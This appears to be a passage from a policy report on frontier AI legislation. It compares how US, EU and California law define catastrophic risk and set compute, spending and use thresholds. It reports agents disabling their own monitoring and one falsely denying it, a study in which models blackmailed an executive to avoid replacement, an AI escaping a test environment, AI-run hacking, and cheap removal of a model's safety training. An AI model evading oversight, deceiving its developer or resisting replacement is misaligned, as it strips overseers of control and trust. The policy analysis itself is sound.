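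The agent's conduct probably fits the bill's list because it was a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. The harm was far below a billion dollars, so the incident was not a catastrophe. It might still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, since an agent that breaks into a health portal could also break into the computers that run a hospital. A regulator would have to show how such a break-in could foreseeably lead to more than 50 casualties.

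The breach fits better under the bill's category of "critical safety incident". Developers must report every such incident, including loss of control of a frontier model, with no minimum for deaths or damage. But the bill does not define loss of control. A developer could argue that an agent that took an illegal shortcut on an assigned task misbehaved but remained under control, because staff could have switched it off.

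It can also be unclear whether the exclusion for public information covers a model's help with weapons. If a model repeats a paragraph about a poison from a public encyclopedia and the user goes on to kill 60 people, the exclusion applies regardless of the death toll. This is reasonable, because the killer could have found the same information in a library. But a model might instead gather public facts from forty papers, translate some of them and explain where this particular user is going wrong. That help was not itself public, and the clause on weapons refers to "assistance", which is broader than information. A court would have to decide whether forty scattered papers are substantially similar to one tailored explanation. The drafters closed one loophole by specifying that information does not become public merely because another general-purpose model will also supply it.

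A wave of political deepfakes would fail nearly every requirement. Thousands of fake videos might show a candidate taking bribes in the week before an election and cause the candidate to lose, but nobody would have died, and losing an election is not property damage. Even if one video set off a riot that killed 60 people, people chose to make and spread it, and making it is not on the list. The drafters left such cases out on purpose. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the July bill would leave rules on how people use and deploy AI, and laws that protect minors, to the states.

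### Systemic risk in Europe and in the International AI Safety Report

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require a single incident, so harm that builds up over thousands of conversations can count. But "significant" is vague, so companies and regulators can disagree for years about what it covers.

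The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists four risks that companies signing it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide whether any apply to their model. CSIS treats manipulation and risks to rights as a category of societal risk that no current American frontier bill covers. Of the two, only manipulation is on the code's compulsory list, so developers have more say over whether a risk to rights counts.

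The words "specific to" could also exclude political deepfakes. A small image generator can make them, so a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. That argument is weaker for a model that writes individual messages to millions of voters.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into three categories by cause. Malicious use means using a model to do harm, for example through fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or weapons. Malfunctions are failures of the model itself, from unreliable answers to loss of control. Systemic risks come from widespread adoption, such as effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The EU uses "systemic risk" differently. European law applies the term to a bioweapon made with a model's help, which the report classes as malicious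 use. Mass unemployment is a systemic risk in the report but hardly features in the European code.

| Case | FRONTIER Act (July text) | EU systemic risk | Category in the International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate suicides linked to one chatbot | Not covered: no single incident, no listed conduct | Possibly, as a risk to public health | Malfunction, or systemic if the cause is wide dependence on chatbots |
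| The Medicare breach | Too small to be a catastrophe; probably reportable as loss of control | Yes, if it points to a wider risk of cyberattack or loss of control | Malfunction |
| Repeating public weapons information | Excluded | Probably not, since the risk is not specific to advanced models | Malicious use |
| A wave of political deepfakes | Not covered: no listed conduct | Possibly, as large-scale manipulation | Malicious use |

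The American definitions take the most extreme part of malicious use and malfunction, and nothing from the report's systemic category.

### Why everyday harms fall outside

People complain about fake nude pictures, dependence on chatbots, fraud, biased hiring, cheating and lost jobs. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only one of these, fraud, which it counts as theft by false pretense. Even fraud qualifies only if an unsupervised model steals more than a billion dollars in a single incident.

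There is a case for such a narrow definition. Developers can plan around a fixed threshold, and Obernolte wants the bill to give them "clear rules of the road" (Office of Rep. Obernolte). A new regulator can also hire virologists and security engineers without needing expertise in schools and employment. Even groups that want stricter law accept that some harms can be handled separately. A September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), asked for binding federal safety standards and compulsory independent audits. Its signatories included Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports, yet it placed further protection for children who use chatbots outside its minimum demands.

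Congress has other proposals for the smaller harms. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Sen. Blackburn's office, describes a duty of care requiring developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, which could cover the chatbot suicides. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate plan for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

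With separate bills, Congress may pass only one. A parent who hears that Congress has passed a strict AI law will probably expect it to cover the fake nude pictures at their child's school, but a law built on the FRONTIER definition would not.

### Evidence on biological weapons

Mass casualties from generative AI are still a forecast, so the evidence concerns what models can do and how they behave. Models do very well in written tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) presents 322 questions about practical laboratory problems that researchers mostly learn to solve by experience. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

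Two trials measured how much models help people with biology tasks that could lead to harm. For its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, and released it under stricter protections. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with access to models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. About 90% of the novices with models reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the safeguards.

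Laboratory work seems much harder to pass on. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the research organisation Active Site (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on harmless tasks that resemble steps in virus research. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Models may have helped with individual tasks, but the estimate was very uncertain, and plausible effects ranged from a quarter less success to 2.6 times as much.

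This is the best trial on the question, and it counts against the idea that a chatbot could turn anyone into a weapon maker in 2025. It is less reassuring about 2026, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference, and because the newest models are far more capable. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may lack only some of the knowledge.

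### Evidence on cyberattack

Evidence on hacking is more direct, because researchers can let a model attack real software on computers they own. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Contractors checked 198 of the model's flaw reports by hand and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos turned known flaws into working attacks 181 times, compared with twice for an earlier Claude model.

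Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. Finding flaws also helps the people who repair them, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos partly to give them a head start.

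Criminals and governments were using weaker models before that. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people approved the most important steps. The FRONTIER Act covers cyberattacks with "no meaningful human oversight", but approving each major step is a form of oversight, so prosecutors of a similar attack might have to rely on the clause about help with cyber weapons.

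### Evidence on loss of control

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This count doesn't show how often the agents misbehave across the enormous number of tasks they perform. OpenAI also decides which failures it looks for and publishes, so the 19 could be most of the serious cases or a small fraction of them.

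Some of the conduct is worrying even where the damage is small. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. According to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested that the agents might merely have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring causes a critical safety incident only if its behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer that can't explain the behaviour would struggle to tell whether it had to report it.

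Models from other developers can also behave badly when researchers try to provoke them. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Extortion is on the FRONTIER Act's list. However, the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, its cosponsor Erin Houchin cited a real incident in a statement carried by Capitol Releases: an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

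### The argument for rules before a catastrophe

Legislators therefore have evidence of dangerous abilities and of agents that sometimes defy instructions, but not of a catastrophe. The argument for adopting binding rules immediately has five premises.

1. There is a real chance that generative AI will contribute to a catastrophe, even though nobody can put a reliable number on it.
2. The loss would be so large that even a small chance of it matters.
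3. Waiting to learn from the first catastrophe would cost too much.
4. Developers will not take enough care unless the law makes them.
5. Binding rules can reduce the risk by enough to justify their cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the use of such probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Forecasters have no series of similar past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so their percentages are guesses that seem more precise than they are. This is a good objection to the claim that the risk is 10%, but a weaker one to the claim that the risk is not negligible, which the hacking results support fairly directly. The evidence for catastrophe through loss of control is weaker, and the evaluator METR judged in October that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because their abilities were still limited.

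The claim that small chances matter rests on multiplication: the expected loss is the probability *p* times the size of the loss *L*. Critics reply that with a large enough *L* one can justify anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the problem vivid in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which a stranger talks a man out of his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward, so that even a minute chance of payment seems worth taking. A legislator can avoid this trap by working backwards. If a rule costs *C* a year and removes a fraction *r* of the risk, it pays for itself when *p* is greater than

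*C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. A hypothetical testing rule that costs $2 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk of an equally costly disaster would be worth having if the chance of that disaster is above one in 800 a year ($2 billion ÷ $1,600 billion). It is possible to judge whether the chance is higher than that without knowing its exact value.

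Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including regulation, because regulation has dangers of its own. This objection is partly right, because a rule that delays a model may also delay a medicine, and such losses belong in *C*. If they raise *C* to $100 billion a year, the chance of disaster has to exceed about one in sixteen for the rule to be worthwhile, which is much harder to believe.

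Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) argues that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case, without relying on probabilities, but only when the threats are realistic, the probabilities are unreliable, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and they care little about the gains they give up. The last condition is the difficult one for AI because it plausibly holds for a few weeks of testing before release, but not for a ban if the gains given up include cures for diseases.

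Learning from accidents works best when small accidents come before large ones and have the same causes. Opponents of early rules can point to aviation, which became very safe as investigators learned from one crash after another. Rules written in advance may also target the wrong danger. With AI agents that defy instructions, small accidents that share causes with larger ones may already be happening, and legislators can learn from the incidents of 2026 without waiting for a disaster. An engineered epidemic might give no warning, because the first one could be the worst.

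Anthropic restricted Mythos before any law required it to, and OpenAI published its agents' failures itself, so the fourth premise may seem unfair to the companies. But ARI argues that companies that disclose voluntarily reveal only what they choose to, and the three months that passed before Australia learned of the Medicare breach support this. Companies also have too little incentive to prevent the largest harms, because a company worth $20 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can lose only $20 billion. One company's restraint does not bind its competitors, and a single careless company may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

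The premise that rules would work has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has measured what fraction of catastrophic risk an audit or an approval requirement removes. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available whatever rules a few American developers have to follow, in which case that fraction, *r*, could be close to zero for some dangers. Supporters can reply that a rule doesn't have to work forever to be useful. If it keeps a new hacking ability out of general circulation for six months, defenders can first fix many of the flaws it would exploit. That is a good argument for security and testing, but it is weaker for biological weapons because six months is not long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

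## Who and what the rules apply to

Once legislators have decided which risks a law should reduce, they have to decide who must obey it. A law that is too narrow may not cover a dangerous model at all, while auditors enforcing one that is too wide spend their time on firms that could not cause a disaster. Legislators can define the scope by the model, the company that develops it, or what people use it for.

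A model rule applies to any model with a certain property, usually the amount of computation used to train it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all start from general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A company rule applies to any developer above a certain size and can cover everything the developer does with AI. A use rule applies to anyone who uses AI for a listed purpose, such as choosing whom to hire, whichever model they use.

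The table applies a simple version of each rule to five invented cases.

| Case | Model rule: over 10²⁶ operations | Company rule: over $1 billion a year on AI research | Use rule: hiring, lending, health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer releases a very capable model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations | Missed | Caught | Caught only where someone uses it for a listed purpose |
| A start-up with 60 staff spends $300 million on one model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Caught | Missed | Caught only where someone uses it for a listed purpose |
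| A leading developer gives an unreleased agent control of its own computers | Caught if the model is above the line | Caught | Missed |
| A small firm retrains a downloaded model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests | Unclear | Missed | Missed |
| An employer ranks job applicants with a small, cheap model | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Most legislators therefore combine criteria. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act select models by computation, then use a financial test to decide which of their developers have the heavier duties.

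### How to count training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a language model, engineers estimate it as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

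Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is six times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the American threshold of 10²⁶. The developer could train the same model on up to 33 trillion tokens before the American laws applied.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (US)? |
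|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China, 2024) | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| The example above | 500 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and only those 37 billion count towards *N*. This design is now common and lets a developer build a large model with much less computation.

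Legislators have good reasons to use training compute as a threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that it tends to rise with a model's abilities and that developers can work it out before anyone can test the finished model. They recommend it as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. A regulator would then use tests to decide what precautions each model needs, and would update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changed.

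But the formula covers only the main round of training, and a law has to specify what else counts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions a legislator would have to settle. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If another model wrote some of the training data, does the computation used to write it count? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, when does training end?

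The FRONTIER Act's July text counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original training run. A recital in the EU AI Act also counts the computation that produces synthetic training data. The FRONTIER text does not mention synthetic data, so one law could cover a model that the other does not, even if both set the same threshold. The American bill also does not distinguish between 8-bit and 16-bit operations, although chips perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast. A developer whose model is near the threshold has some room to choose a counting method that keeps the model below it.

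Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that training compute leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. OpenAI's o1, introduced in 2024, works through a problem at length before replying and does better the longer it works. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Hundreds of copies of a small model can also work together on one task, and a rule based on training compute does not account for the number of copies running.

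### Why a fixed line loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on one scale to compare models from different years, and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It would fall below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

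The rate is uncertain. A 2024 study of language models, also led by Anson Ho, found that the computation needed for a given ability halved about every eight months. After two years, the same ability would take an eighth of the computation, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still just above the European threshold. At either rate, a model covered by an American law on the day it passed can have an equally capable successor outside the law two years later.

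This seems to have happened already. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his article is mainly about training loss as a measure for limiting progress. It attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute are typically too high. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

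Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned the same day that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. An incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had already fallen outside regulation for this reason. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ as a starting point when California was considering SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's own models than of most competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for recommending a rule that it expects would burden it more than most rivals, although only Anthropic can check its claim about efficiency.

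Nobody outside the companies can reliably list the current models above 10²⁶ operations. Developers usually keep the figures secret for competitive reasons, and Anthropic gave a statement about "most" of its models, not a number for each. In a discussion started by backslashN (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are above the line, that Opus 5.5 probably is too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it. Nesov was unsure about Opus 5.0. These are informed guesses, but Nesov's earlier estimate for the Opus 4 series, about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, was at least three times what now seems likely.

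If skilled outsiders' estimates of a model's compute can be wrong by a factor of three, a regulator cannot tell from public information whether a developer has wrongly treated a model as below the threshold. A law with a compute threshold therefore needs to make developers report the figure to the government, including for models somewhat below the threshold, and let the regulator inspect the records behind it.

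### Should the line move up or down?

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time as developers train more large ones, even while some of the most capable models stay below it. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, concluded from its own projections that regulators must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

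Whether legislators should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If they want to watch the few most advanced models, whose abilities nobody yet understands, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If they want to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, it should fall as efficiency improves, because a model trained with less computing power could help make an equally deadly weapon. Hacking falls between these cases because an old model becomes less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find.

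Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation but could not lower them. Yet the thresholds must cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could shut down a power grid, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it. Allowing only increases makes more sense for revenue and spending, because inflation alone will push more companies over a fixed dollar amount. Trahan's revision of the bill may treat the thresholds differently.

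Only California's legislature can widen or narrow who SB 53 covers. An early draft gave the state's attorney general authority over the definitions, but the final version removed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state's Department of Technology instead recommends changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it must consider, including whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute is easy for developers to assess early, but Kaplan's disclosure suggests that it is hard for outsiders to verify.

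Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ has determined opponents. In October David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill with that threshold and attributed it to Anthropic. He argued that the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The forecast of up to 306 models gives this argument some support, but the cost also depends on what the law requires. Reporting a training run and taking a standard set of tests would cost a start-up far less than a full audit, and legislators can reserve the audit for models that do worryingly well on the tests.

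Legislators could also set a threshold that adjusts automatically. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable. But developers would have to know the size of the largest run, which is usually secret. If one company trained a much larger model, its competitors' models could also suddenly fall outside the rule while remaining just as dangerous.

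The European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, and presumes that the model has a large effect on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

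This power would let the Commission designate an efficient model that is as capable as much larger ones. But somebody has to notice the model first, and test results and user numbers usually become available only after release. Designation would therefore often come too late to prevent harm during internal use or in the first weeks on the market. The power also makes the law less predictable, since a start-up that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations can't be sure which rules will apply to it. Publishing the test scores that normally lead to designation would reduce that uncertainty, and regular reports from developers just below the threshold would help the Commission act sooner.

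### Rules for companies

The FRONTIER Act's July text sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. To qualify for either of the two higher tiers, a developer must meet tests for both revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
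|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed independent verifier assess whether the precautions are adequate |

The bill counts a company and its affiliates together, so a developer cannot avoid a tier by moving its research to a subsidiary. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", Ripon Advance reported. SB 53 has simpler tiers. All developers above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new model, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, according to the California State Assembly.

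Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up could raise $4 billion from investors, spend it on one extremely capable model and use the model only for its own research. With no customers, it would have almost no revenue. Under the July text it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. SB 53 would also exempt it from writing a framework. Yet this company might have more reason than most to take risks, since it would have to produce something impressive before the money ran out. Legislators could cover such companies by classing a developer as large if either its revenue or its spending is high enough.

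Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and start with the company. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past calendar year or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with banking, which a regulator has to keep watching because one bad decision can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They contrast it with medicines, which a regulator can approve once because they rarely become riskier after they leave the factory.

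The strongest argument for regulating companies rather than individual models concerns risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build powerful models, or hire a saboteur who disables its safety systems. It might also create a risk by connecting a model that can act skilfully by itself to another that can provide detailed information about dangerous viruses. Testing each model separately could miss all of these risks. A company rule would also have covered Anthropic's 2026 models, however efficiently the company trained them.

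They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer corrections than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models. They counted five to ten such firms in the United States in 2025. This is plausible, but falling costs weaken a spending threshold too. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year and computing prices stay constant, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $28 million in two years. The leading companies will still be above the threshold, since they spend their savings on larger projects, but a newcomer that reproduces their older and possibly dangerous models will be below it. A company rule therefore keeps up with the frontier but doesn't reliably cover dangerous abilities once they become cheap.

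*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, was sceptical of general measures of a developer's size because small organisations can build very capable models. It favoured combining compute with other measures. Its criticism of size measures applies more to headcount and revenue than to spending on AI research, which is closer to what makes a developer powerful. Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses a spending threshold of this kind and no compute threshold. It would apply to a company that had spent at least $100 million over the previous year and had put at least $5 million into a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

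California may now abandon size as the main test. In November Newsom's administration recommended that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Covering all companies would stop small developers from escaping the law, but the state would have to decide who counts as an AI company. Sacks's complaint about start-ups would be much more convincing if a five-person firm that built a recipe assistant on someone else's model had to pay for the same testing as OpenAI.

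### Dangerous abilities as the trigger

Compute and spending are only indirect measures of danger, so legislators might prefer to measure danger directly. A law could apply to any model that scores above a set threshold on a virology test, or that can break into a simulated company network without help. It would then cover dangerous models and exempt harmless ones, whatever they cost to train.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have two main objections. First, researchers disagree about which results should cause alarm, especially for traits such as a tendency to deceive. Second, developers would have an incentive to avoid testing. If discovering that a model can design a pathogen subjects a company to years of inspections, its managers may decide not to pay for the experiment. The public still depends heavily on developers for information about what their models can do, so a law that discouraged testing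 could leave everyone less informed.

A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but it learns about a model's abilities only during or after training. A law that applies only after a dangerous test result therefore does not require anyone to protect the weights from theft before then.

These objections are weaker if the law requires every developer above a fairly low compute or spending threshold to have outsiders test its models, and attaches the expensive duties to the results. A developer could not avoid those duties by not looking for the abilities that trigger them, because it would not choose the tests. Some firms would try to train a model to do badly on the tests, so the testers would need to keep some of them secret and look for hidden abilities. Developers below the threshold would still escape testing, but legislators can reduce that gap for a few dangers by setting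 a lower threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

### Rules about uses

A use rule regulates what people do with a model rather than the model itself. It suits harms that depend on the setting, such as biased hiring, because an employer can check its own decisions for bias, while the developer never sees them. It also covers small and old models, which can produce biased results as easily as large, new ones.

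Rules on how AI is used are much less suited to catastrophic risk. An agent could escape from a developer's computers during training, before it has any customers. Customers would also have little chance of detecting that a model had learned to deceive people, and might be deceived themselves. Criminals planning to use a model to attack a hospital would ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that legislators would also have to foresee the dangerous uses of a technology that keeps acquiring new ones.

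Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use rules are harsher, although many people assume they are gentler because they leave developers free to experiment. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar things. The bill exempted small businesses, but it defined a "decision" so broadly that it could include the minor choices leading up to one. A company might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, or to use a chatbot to help write the job description.

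The example shows how a loose definition can impose paperwork across the whole economy, but it is less persuasive as an argument against rules on uses in general. A legislator could limit the duty to software that scores or rejects applicants, which would exclude the social media advertisement. Employers could then concentrate on the paired-résumé tests that detect bias. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that some rules on uses may be justified. Their proposal addresses the risks of the most advanced systems and leaves specialised programs, such as those that process insurance claims, to other laws.

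### Models made from other models

Compute thresholds work best when each developer trains its models from scratch. Many developers now start from someone else's model, which can give them a capable system with very little additional computation.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger model's answers to many questions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to retrain several small open-weight models from other companies. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests.

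A student model can easily stay below the thresholds. Suppose its teacher has 500 billion parameters, took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and writes one trillion tokens of lessons. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the lessons take 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 10²⁴ operations. The student has 50 billion parameters and trains on ten trillion tokens, including the lessons, which takes another 3 × 10²⁴. Even if the law counts the operations used to write the lessons, the student's total is 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American one. That total excludes the 2 × 10²⁶ operations used to train the teacher, though the student owes much of its ability to them.

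The FRONTIER Act's July text counts the computation from "a preceding foundation model" when a developer fine-tunes or otherwise modifies it. A distilled model is usually a separate model with its own weights, so its developer could argue that it modified nothing. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. That threshold would cover a serious commercial project and exclude coursework, but if efficiency improves sixfold each year, $5 million will soon pay for a much more capable model.

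A rule that applies to a whole company covers a "student" model, one trained on the answers of a "teacher" model, if the same company develops both. OpenAI and Anthropic may well make their cheaper products this way. The rule fails when an outsider pays for access to a leading model and trains a student on its answers, as OpenAI said in January 2025 it had evidence DeepSeek had done. The teacher's developer is then in the best position to act, because it can see one customer sending millions of systematic questions. A law could require the developer to watch for such copying, whatever the size of the student.

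Firms that modify a model's weights raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a second firm adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of further training. Under the FRONTIER text, the result appears to be a frontier model, since the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. It is less clear that either firm is a frontier developer. The original developer never trained a model above the threshold, and the second firm performed less than a fifth of the operations. If the second firm counts, so might a hobbyist who makes a trivial change to a model already above the threshold. The bill's revenue and spending tests would exempt the hobbyist from most duties, but probably the second firm too.

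Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The duties cover only the modification, so the firm does not have to account for the original developer's choices.

The one-third rule protects the many businesses that make small adjustments, such as teaching a model the vocabulary of insurance. But the amount of computation used is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat with one graphics chip and a budget of less than $200. A firm that did the same to a far more capable model would be below the one-third threshold by a factor of many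 thousands. Legislators could instead base duties on the kind of change. Anyone who removed a model's safeguards against weapons or hacking and offered it to the public would then have to meet the same safety requirements as its original developer. This could be enforced against companies that sell altered models openly, but it would do little about someone who shares one anonymously.

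## Oversight while a model is being built and tested

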